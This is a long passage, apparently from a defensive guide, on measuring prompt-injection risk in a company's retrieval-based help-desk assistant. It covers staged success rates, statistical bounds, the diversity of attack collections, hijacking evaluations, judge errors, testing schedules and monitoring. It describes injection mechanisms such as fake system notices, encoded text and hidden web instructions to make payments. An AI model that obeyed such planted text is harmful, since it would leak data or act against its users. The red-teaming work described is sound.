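If the testers send the help desk the customer's email about rejected passwords, ask the assistant 50 related questions and see no harmful ticket update, the email may be harmless, or the attack may work too rarely to show up in 50 questions.

### One rate from four stages

To succeed, the email's text has to survive the mail filter and parser, the search has to return it, the model has to obey it and the resulting action has to take effect. For one question, the probability of all four is

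P(success) = P(survives) × P(fetched | survives) × P(obeyed | fetched) × P(effect | obeyed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor covers only the cases that got through the stage before it. The values below are invented.

| Stage | Probability | Cases left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The text survives the mail filter and parser | 0.8 | 800 |
| The text meets the retrieval condition and reaches the top five | 0.3 | 240 |
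| The model offers the ticket update that the customer asked for | 0.1 | 24 |
| The employee approves the update | 0.5 | 12 |

The attack therefore succeeds for 1.2 percent of questions. If the outcomes are independent, so that one tells the tester nothing about the next, the probability of no success in n questions is

(1 − 0.012)^n.

With 50 questions, the test has a 55 percent chance of missing an attack that works. With 200 questions, that chance falls to about 9 percent, but the extra questions help only if they are relevant. If 150 of the 200 are about printers, the search will almost never return an email about passwords in response to them, so the test is hardly better than the one with 50.

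At a success rate of 1.2 percent, the attack works about once in 83 relevant questions. If employees ask 40 of those a week, the company can expect a leak roughly every two weeks, even though the testers may well have reported no problems.

Logs show the testers how far the email got, even if no update follows. In a 50-question test where the email survives parsing, the search returns it about 15 times on average, so the logs show that the path is open as far as the model. The testers can then use forced inclusion to run the model stage several hundred more times.

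Testers can't always multiply retrieval and obedience rates from separate tests. Suppose the search returns planted email A for 60 percent of questions, but the model never obeys it. The search never returns planted email B, a blunt instruction, but the model obeys it in 20 percent of the runs where testers force its inclusion. The average retrieval rate is 30 percent and the average obedience rate is 10 percent, which multiply to 3 percent, yet neither email can succeed. Testers need the obedience rate among texts that the search returned.

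### Why 200 trials may be worth far fewer

Repeated trials are not independent in most RAG tests. While the index stays the same, the same question usually retrieves the same chunks, so repeating it retests the model but not the search. The parser also processes each email only once, so if it drops the planted text, the injection will fail on every later question.

With the invented values, the design of the test makes a large difference:

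| How the testers arrange 200 trials | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| A separate email and a separate question for each trial | 91% |
| One email and 200 different questions | 76% |
| One email and one question, asked 200 times | 24% |

The average success rate is 1.2 percent in every row, but in the last row the email has only a 24 percent chance (0.8 × 0.3) of reaching the prompt. 200 repeats will almost certainly produce a success if the email reaches the prompt, but no number of repeats will if it doesn't. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore vary the emails and questions first, and repeat each combination only often enough to measure how much the model's behaviour varies.

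### What zero successes can rule out

A clean test still sets a limit on how high the success rate could be. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 50 trials without a success, it gives an upper bound of about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence. The confidence level describes the method, meaning that if the true rate were 6 percent or more, a 50-question test would produce no successes at most about one time in 20. A rate of 1.2 percent is well below the bound, so the test can't rule it out. The testers would need about 250 trials without a success to do that, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent.

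Repeating questions weakens the bound. If the 50 trials consist of five questions asked ten times each, the testers have only five independent trials of the search, and the exact bound for five is 45 percent. The later stages also have fewer trials than the reported total. If the search returned the planted text for 15 of the 50 questions and the model never followed it, the bound on how often the model follows planted text it receives is 18 percent.

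More seriously, the bound covers only the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several standard attacks against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 420 combinations of user task and attacker goal. An old attack that tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions never succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.7 percent on its success rate. Another attack, which imitates the hidden formatting that separates speakers in a chat, succeeded in 33.1 percent of the same cases. A tester who tried only the old attack could have reported the 0.7 percent bound correctly but badly underestimated the model's vulnerability to injection.

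Running the old attack ten thousand times would have tightened the bound on its success rate, but would not have measured the other attack's. The rule of three can cover attacks in general only if the testers sample at random from everything an attacker might try, and nobody has a complete list of those attacks.

### Why a count of attacks is not coverage

Suppliers of testing tools like to report how many successful attacks they have found. He et al. tested whether a larger number is more useful to a defender. They ran two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, on 560 simulated tasks. Both tools train an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that work. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and collected 4,282.

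The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, each to resist one of the collections. They attacked both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three methods that were absent from the training of either copy. One method was fixed, while the other two rewrote their texts for up to about 250 attempts per task. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 percent of the tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5 percent.

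He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and added their own tool, PIPETTE-Red. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

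| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's | On PIPETTE-Red's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024), reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but the gap is large only in the first row and is one or two tasks in the others. Even the large gap is uncertain, because with 40 tasks the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at about 33 to 62 percent for PISmith and 16 to 43 percent for RL-Hammer. The experiment is decent evidence that a larger collection does not necessarily help a defender, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

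PIPETTE-Red, in the last column, collected the most attacks on Qwen3-4B (8,299), and training on them gave the best defence in every row, so having many attacks was not in itself the problem. He et al. think variety is the important difference. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can collect more rewards by reusing the trick on other tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so the same trick can count as new if it includes a different phrase or opens with an irrelevant sentence.

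PIPETTE-Red has a language model describe how each successful text redirects the agent, and reduces the descriptions to 32 basic strategies. It gives an extra reward for a success that the known strategies do not explain. The researchers compared its collection of attacks with those from RL-Hammer and PISmith by measuring how well the strategies in each collection explained attacks from outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red's collection reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early.

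A language model gave these scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that poor variety is the only cause of the gap. The 40 tasks were deliberately hard to defend, since simple attacks had already worked on every one against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore come from a stress test and would probably be lower on a random selection of tasks.

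The practical question for a buyer is how many of a supplier's thousands of successful attacks were really the same attack, which Zorz (2026) raises in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. At the help desk, coverage also includes where the text enters and what the attacker wants. If a supplier sends 3,000 emails that all contain an instruction to message an outside address, it has tested only one of the test plan's seven rows, though thoroughly.

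### New attacks and repeated attempts

A US government experiment shows how much a measured hijacking rate can change while the model stays the same. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. Its staff tested agents running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates are now out of date, but the way they changed is still instructive.

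The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model. They developed them on a random selection of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured them on the rest, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings (travel, banking and Slack).

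As in the 12-defence study, the low figure came from attacks that nobody had designed for the target.

CAISI also measured repeated attempts at five attack tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt at each task to 80 percent after 25. As in the graphical-interface tests of Opus 4.6, the rate rose less than it would have if the attempts were independent. An average over such different tasks can hide the result that matters most, and CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

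Safeguards slow a persistent attacker but don't necessarily stop one. VentureBeat reports that in the Opus 4.6 tests, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

Whether repetition helps an attacker depends partly on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. Suppose a tester tries an attack once per question and it succeeds for 10 percent of questions. This result is consistent with two different systems. At a low temperature, the attack might always work for one question in ten and never for the others, so 25 attempts per question would still succeed for only 10 percent of questions. At a higher temperature, every question might have a 10 percent chance on each attempt, so at least one of 25 attempts would succeed for 93 percent of questions.

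Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw a milder version of this in attacks by users on a chat model. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, while the rates for individual prompts spread over many more values. They argue that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things, such as a rate for single attempts and a rate for the best of many attempts. This is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

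Success rates can also have different denominators. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a public contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, calculated success rates over all of the roughly 272,000 attempts, including people's early failures. He and colleagues calculated theirs over tasks, and counted a task as hijacked if any of about 250 attempts worked. The second method would give a much higher success rate for the same attacker and model.

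The contest also shows that a test result depends on which model the attacks were collected on. According to CAISI, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but attacks that worked on the weaker models did not often work on the more resistant ones. If the help desk's testers collect attacks on an old model and then try them on its stronger replacement, a low success rate is to be expected, so they will learn little from it.

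### Errors by automated judges

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the success criterion, which defines a harmful result, from the judge, the person or program that applies it to each attempt. Either can be flawed. If the assistant replies that a ticket gives one telephone number for the IT department and the intranet gives another, two careful people might disagree about whether the planted number has done harm. The testers have to settle that in the criterion before they start, because a better judge won't resolve it.

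When harmful results are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false reports. If p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, the measured rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p).

If the true success rate is 1.2 percent, as in the worked example, 1,000 trials contain 12 real successes. A judge that detects 90 percent of real successes (s = 0.9) and marks 2 percent of failures as successes (f = 0.02) will flag about 11 of those 12, along with about 20 of the 988 failures. The reported rate is then 3.1 percent, more than twice the true one, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

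Repeated attempts make the judge's errors matter more. If a judge mislabels 2 percent of failed attacks as successes, and testers stop at the first apparent success, they have a 40 percent chance of recording a false success within 25 attempts. A system that resists every attack could therefore get an attack success rate of 40 percent.

Testers who read only the reported successes can remove the false ones but will not find the successes the judge missed, so they should also read a random sample of the apparent failures. Once a person has checked enough attempts, testers can estimate s and f and correct the measured rate.

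A trace outside the model, such as a message in the testers' mailbox, needs no such judgement. He and colleagues also avoided it when deciding whether their adaptive attacks had succeeded. A language model scored the failed texts to guide the next attempts, but a fixed program in AgentDojo checked whether the attacker's task had been done. An inaccurate score could therefore make the search miss an attack, but could not create a false success.

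Fixed programs have their own errors, which they repeat every time. CAISI's staff had to repair bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before their tests, which is one reason two results from the same benchmark may not be comparable.

### What a report must state

The report needs to include enough detail for another tester to repeat the test and get a similar rate. The results may not be identical, because the system's answers vary.

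| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, temperature, system prompt and date | The supplier may have changed the model since the test |
| Number of documents, chunk size, embedding model, K and any reranker | A change in retrieval can look like a change in the model |
| The planted texts, their sources and the route each took into the corpus | Nobody can tell which injection paths the test covered |
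| The questions, and how many times the testers asked each one | Repeats can pass for independent trials |
| Attempts allowed per case, and what the attacker learned after each | Readers may compare single attempts with the best of many |
| Successes and trials at every stage | A single rate hides where the attack stopped |
| The success criterion, the judge and its error rates | False successes can outnumber real ones |
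| The share of ordinary tasks the system still completed | A system that does very little can look secure |

He and colleagues' results show why the last row is included. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B was hijacked in only 6 of 40 tasks, but it completed just 15 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 40 percent before the training. Some of its resistance may have been failure to do anything.

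The planted texts should go in a restricted appendix, since they are working attacks on a live system. If the testers discarded any texts, the report should state how many, because a rate for the best five of 500 texts describes a different attacker from a rate for all 500.

To learn why two results differ, testers have to change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents what its title calls an "adaptive, isolated-variable method" from a study of 14 models. Adapting the attack makes it hard to isolate a variable, because an adaptive attacker writes different texts for each model, so the model is no longer the only thing that changes. To rank 14 models fairly, testers would need to give the attacker the same number of attempts, the same feedback and the same success criterion for each, and publish those conditions with the rates.

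A result for the help desk might be reported as 3 successes in 200 trials, from 40 questions asked five times each, with one planted email. That is more useful than "1.5 percent" if the report also lists the questions that succeeded. If all three successes came from the same question, that question produced a leak in three of its five runs, and the other 39 produced none. The company should begin with the chunks that the search returned for that question.

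## How often to test, and what frequent testing cannot do

A result of 3 successes in 200 trials describes the help desk on the day of the test. Afterward, the company may replace a component, a supplier may update one, employees and strangers will add text to the corpus, and attackers may learn new techniques. How often to test depends on how quickly these changes happen and how much each can alter the result.

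### What makes a result go stale

| Change | What it can alter | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model or its version | How often the model obeys planted text | The company, or the supplier of a hosted model |
| Embedding model or reranker | Which planted texts reach the top five | The company, or the supplier of a hosted search service |
| Parser | Which hidden text gets into the chunks | The company, or the supplier of a hosted parser |
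| Chunk size or overlap | Whether a planted passage stays whole | The company |
| Tools and their permissions | What an obeyed instruction can do | The company, or the maker of a connected system |
| Documents | How much competition planted text faces | Anyone who can write to a source |
| Writers | Where an attack can start | Any team that opens a new form or mailbox |
| Attack techniques | Whether an earlier failure still means anything | Attackers and researchers |

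The developers of *raginject* warn that a new model, an edited system prompt or a different chunk size can weaken a pipeline without any visible sign. Changing the model alone can reverse a test result. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the same planted page led 4 of 26 models to pay. A company that moved from one of the other 22 models to one of these four would have a new vulnerability without any change to its documents or permissions.

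Suppliers can make several of these changes without asking. A company that calls a hosted model by a general name instead of a dated version may get a new version overnight. Pinning a dated version prevents this until the supplier retires it, but the supplier may still adjust the filters around the model. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak without any action by customers, and a supplier can introduce a weakness in the same way without customers noticing. The help desk should therefore record the model version with every answer and run some tests even when the company has changed nothing.

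### What the rules require

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires an internal penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, according to WithPCI's copy of the requirement, *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. Companies may instead meet the requirement's objective in their own way, which means testing "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks". For a system that reads email from strangers, that could be much more often than once a year.

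The standard's examples of significant change include new or replaced software, changes in the flow or storage of card data, and changes to the boundary of the protected network. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* explains that version 4.0 counts every listed activity as significant. The later wording in WithPCI's *Description of Timeframes Used in PCI DSS Requirements* is looser and requires a company to evaluate whether each activity is significant. Replacing a language model inside the protected network looks like replacing software, so the company would at least have to evaluate it. New documents fit none of these examples unless they affect card data. The help desk would come under the standard only if it handled card data, which might happen if customers put card numbers in their tickets.

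The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial companies. Its most demanding exercise is the threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate real adversaries. Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* reproduces the rule that companies identified for these tests must carry them out on live systems at least every three years, though a regulator can ask for a longer or shorter interval. DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full* says the active phase lasts at least 12 weeks and the testers' report is due four weeks later. A RAG pipeline may go through several models in three years.

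DORA also regulates contracts with technology suppliers. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a supplier that supports a critical function must report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed service. It must also cooperate in threat-led tests and allow continuous monitoring of its performance. The article on contracts requires notice before a supplier moves data to another region but doesn't mention model versions. A supplier could argue that it had nothing to report if its new model still met its targets for speed and availability. A company outside finance can ask for similar terms, and should also ask for notice of model changes.

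Guidance written for AI is less exact. The OWASP AI Exchange tells companies to run tests "regularly, at least before deployment" and to update the attacks as the state of the art changes. It also advises them to keep attacks in the test set even when they have accepted the risk, in case circumstances change. For example, text that makes the help desk's model write an unwanted message is a minor problem until the company adds a tool that can send it.

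None of these rules defines which changes to the corpus are significant, so the company has to do so itself. If every new document counted, the help desk's mailbox alone would trigger 200 retests each working day. A more practical definition would cover new sources, new groups of writers and new routes between sources, such as a script that copies solved tickets to the intranet.

### New principles and new wordings

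Research on injection is appearing quickly. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares 29 schemes for classifying injections and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety training). Five of the schemes date from 2023, nine from 2024, three from 2025 and eleven from 2026, though a few of the 2026 schemes are new editions of older lists, such as OWASP's. More attack software is appearing too, including two automated attackers, PIPETTE-Red and the one presented in *AutoPI* (2026), which both came out in November 2026.

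These counts show how active researchers are, but a new catalogue entry may be an old attack in different words. Damianakis and Psounis therefore sort attacks by how the text gets a model to comply, ignoring what it asks for and how it arrives. They identify six mechanisms, divided into 34 techniques. They then label 4,663 attack texts from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from a contest in which people revised their attacks against a defended email assistant.

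| What the attacker works on | Benchmark texts | Contest texts |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself, such as a plain order | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source, such as a fake system notice | 35% | 76% |
| How easily a check can read the text, such as encoding it | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
| The situation, such as a fictional setting | 14% | 4% |
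| The form of the reply, such as a ban on refusing | 8% | 12% |

One text can use several mechanisms, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

Damianakis and Psounis tested whether six mechanisms were enough by reviewing 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 to at least one mechanism. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, and none required a seventh mechanism. In their view, attacks through tool descriptions, an agent's memory or messages between agents deliver familiar texts by new routes.

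This suggests that the basic principles change slowly. But the six mechanisms are broad, and the researchers who devised them also did the sorting. They would also be slow to recognise a seventh mechanism, because their criteria require it to appear in at least three independent sources. The scheme deliberately leaves out the delivery route, which Damianakis and Psounis say was the decisive trick in many real incidents. It also doesn't cover a false telephone number, because that contains no instruction.

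The company needs frequent tests mainly for the parts of the pipeline that judge text, because new wording can get an email past a filter but not past a program that refuses the recipient.

### What attackers have adopted so far

Surveys of the public web give some idea of how often attackers use the techniques described in research papers. Google searched repeated snapshots of a web archive, each with two to three billion pages, and found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the numbers behind that percentage. Most of the injections it found were crude, and it saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

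*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports that 54 templates account for 95 percent of the 15,300 injections that Rai cites, and that 99 percent of the injections directly tell the model to abandon its task. In the part of the sample that came from a general web archive, site operators wrote 81 percent of the injections. Another 220, or 1.8 percent, came from people posting comments and similar material, who are the closest match to a stranger emailing the help desk. Many injections were meant to protect a site's content or expose automated visitors, not to attack anyone.

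Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to such pages. Compliance reached 8 percent for smaller models that received a page as plain text, but only 0.2 to 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure. The higher rate is a concern for RAG because many parsers produce plain text.

Both surveys probably underestimate how inventive attackers are. Google began with well-known phrases, and Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 of them, so neither would have found the customer's polite request about his ticket. A web survey also can't cover private mailboxes.

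Other reports suggest that attackers are becoming more serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a page, found by the security company Forcepoint, with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Forcepoint lists indexing for RAG among the activities at risk. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and thought this suggested organised tools. By August, criminals were developing tools to target AI agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

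### A simple model of exposure

A company can estimate what a testing interval means with three numbers: a, the average number of new techniques a month; w, the chance that each works on its own system; and t, the months since the last test. If techniques appear at random times and work or fail independently, the chance that at least one untested technique works is

1 − e^(−a × w × t).

The surveys don't give values for a or w, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 4 new techniques appear each month and each has a 10 percent chance of working on the help desk.

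| Time between tests | Chance that an untested technique works just before the next test | Average share of the time with such a technique |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a month | 10% | 5% |
| 1 month | 33% | 18% |
| 3 months | 70% | 42% |
| 12 months | 99% | 79% |

On these assumptions, a company that tests once a year is nearly certain to have a gap by the end of the year. It could replace the invented 10 percent with its own figure by recording what share of newly published techniques work when its testers first try them.

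The model assumes that every test finds every working technique. If a monthly test finds only 60 percent of them, the rest remain until a later test finds them. In the long run, this raises the chance of a gap from 33 to 49 percent just before a test, and from zero to 23 percent just after one.

The model also assumes instant repairs. If tests are T months apart and a repair takes R months, a working technique stays open for an average of

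T/2 + R

months. Repair times vary enormously, from the few hours McKinsey reported for Lilli to about four months for EchoLeak. With a four-month repair, moving from quarterly to weekly tests cuts the average exposure only from 5.5 to about 4.1 months. With a one-day repair, the same move cuts it by about 90 percent. A company that already has a backlog of unrepaired findings would gain more from hiring an engineer than from buying more tests.

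The model also doesn't account for whether anyone uses the technique. If attackers try only one in ten of the new techniques on companies like this one, the 70 percent figure for three months falls to 11 percent. Google's survey supports a reduction like this for now, but one determined attacker targeting this company could make it irrelevant.

Finally, techniques are not independent. If all four in a month are versions of the same trick, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the monthly chance is closer to 10 percent than to 33. The calculation also counts only new techniques, so it ignores the chance that an old one will start working again after a model change.

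### A schedule for the help desk

No standard gives testing intervals for RAG systems, so the intervals below are judgements based on how fast each kind of change happens and how much each kind of test costs.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| After every change to a component, prompt, tool or permission, and every night | Reruns the regression set, the saved collection of past attacks |
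| Every two weeks, and after a change of model | Runs an automated search on the full-size copy, taking one row of the test plan at a time |
| Every six months, and before a new tool, source or group of writers goes live | Has skilled people attack the system |
| Every week | Checks supplier notices, public records of software flaws and the list of people who can write to each source |

The nightly run is meant to catch changes that suppliers make. Suppose it tries each attack five times. If a supplier's update makes a previously harmless attack work 10 percent of the time, one night's run has a 41 percent chance of revealing it. After seven nights the chance is about 97 percent, provided the search still returns the planted text.

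Whether saved attacks are still retrieved needs checking, because new documents can push them out of the top five results. *raginject*'s developers found that even an attack spliced into a copy of a relevant page reached the top four only about half the time in a corpus of 3,914 pages. If the number of retrieved attacks drops from 50 to 20, the company can learn much less from a steady success rate.

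Several of *raginject*'s examples automatically block a software change if the pipeline resists fewer than 80 percent of the attacks. A change could therefore pass even if ten of the tool's 52 standard attacks succeeded. The help desk would do better to block any change that lets a previously blocked attack send data or take an action, and to tolerate some variation in the results of attacks that only alter the wording of an answer.

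Running the regression set is cheap. *raginject*'s developers say a full run with the default judge costs nothing and takes milliseconds, though this excludes the pipeline's own language model calls. One run of Guy's automated search took two to three hours with a person supervising. Building new triggers for 100 common questions after a change of embedding model would cost about $21 at the price Chang and colleagues report. Human testing is much more expensive, so the schedule includes it only after changes that open a new injection path.

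The automated search would cover all seven rows of the test plan in 14 weeks if it tested one row every two weeks. The company could start with the rows where a successful attack would send data outside the company.

### What more testing will not find

A regression set can only show that known attacks still fail. *raginject*'s developers keep their attacks fixed so that companies can compare runs, and acknowledge that the tool will not discover new ones. A set's coverage also depends on where its attacks come from. Damianakis and Psounis found that the agent benchmarks researchers commonly use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the six mechanisms. Encoded and reworded texts made up 5 percent of the benchmark sample but 69 percent of the contest sample. A system could therefore pass tests copied from such benchmarks every night, even if those tests didn't include the methods people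 use against defended systems. The contest involved one simulated email assistant, so attackers of a different system might favour a different mix of methods.

An automated search can produce new texts, but He and colleagues found that it tends to repeat a technique that has worked. Running the same search every two weeks may therefore test mostly the same techniques each time. *AutoPI* measures this repetition in two ways for an attacker tested against a fixed target. Coverage is the share of known techniques that appear in at least one successful text. The second measure compares the techniques in pairs of successful texts, and runs from 0 when every text uses the same ones to 1 when no two texts have any in common.

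Coverage tends to rise with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* compares attackers on equal-sized samples. A company could compare its own search results the same way. If the first 30 successes in June and the first 30 in July use the same three techniques, the company should change its search method before paying for August's tests. Even full coverage of a list of techniques gives no information about techniques missing from the list.

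Skilled people are better at finding a path that nobody has described, such as the one through the ticket system. But few testers are likely to know both search engineering and offensive security, the combination that OWASP AI Exchange asks for. Their work also takes time. With the exposure model's invented values, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one new working technique appears during a 12-week DORA test. The testers may learn of it and try it, but they can't guarantee that they will.

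### Cover between tests

Because tests leave gaps, the company needs protection that works between tests. Restricting what the assistant can do is the most dependable kind, since a new technique does not give a program permissions it lacks. If tighter limits reduced the chance that a new technique causes harm from 10 to 2 percent, the risk after three months would fall from 70 to 21 percent, by the exposure model's rough estimate. To reach 21 percent by testing alone, the company would have to test about every 18 days.

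Monitoring can catch harm that the limits allow, but alarms based on suspicious phrases often flag harmless text. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 passages in the general web archive that matched their phrases, and 57 percent were harmless text such as tutorials. Google also got false matches from articles about prompt injection. A help desk with its own security guidance might see many false alarms.

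Monitoring actions is easier. The help desk could flag every ticket update where the customer who will receive the note also wrote one of the five chunks in the prompt. That rule would catch the leak of the login server's address without anyone having to judge what the email meant. But if the ticket system sends the note within a minute and staff don't read alarms until the next morning, they will learn of the leak too late to stop it, so the program should hold each flagged note until someone has checked it.

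When researchers publish a new attack technique, the company can also search its 40,000 documents and its logs of past prompts for signs of it before writing a test. This works for attacks with a recognisable feature, such as invisible characters, but is much less useful for a plausible falsehood.

People can notice problems that neither tests nor alarms were designed to find. An employee may notice, for example, that the assistant offered to update a ticket she never mentioned. She needs a simple way to report it, and whoever receives the report must be able to look up the full prompt and the retrieved chunks. Outside researchers need a published contact and a policy that covers the live assistant. Someone who understands indirect injection should read their reports, given that Slack at first judged PromptArmor's evidence insufficient. The company can then add each confirmed report to the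 regression set.

### How large developers test continuously

In the account of its web survey, Google says its continuing work on Gemini models includes attacks on its systems by internal red teams and a reward programme for outside researchers who report vulnerabilities. It calls the red teams' work relentless, but does not say how often they test, how many attacks succeed or how long repairs take. Microsoft similarly says it looks for variants whenever it fixes a reported injection flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results for new models. These results are more informative about a particular version, but don't show what happens between releases.

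A reward programme suits companies with many users and a product that strangers can legally examine. The help desk is internal, so few outsiders could test it without an employee account, and inviting them to try would create a risk. The company can still adopt the practice of looking for variants of a known flaw, at much lower cost. For example, after it stops notes from exposing internal addresses to customers, its engineers can check every other system that forwards the assistant's messages for the same flaw.

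The developers' work makes a model less likely to obey planted text, and companies that use the model benefit without doing anything. That work does not cover the permissions, sources and connected programs that each company adds. Google could improve Gemini every week without learning that a particular company's ticket system emails new notes to customers, so the company has to test that path itself.
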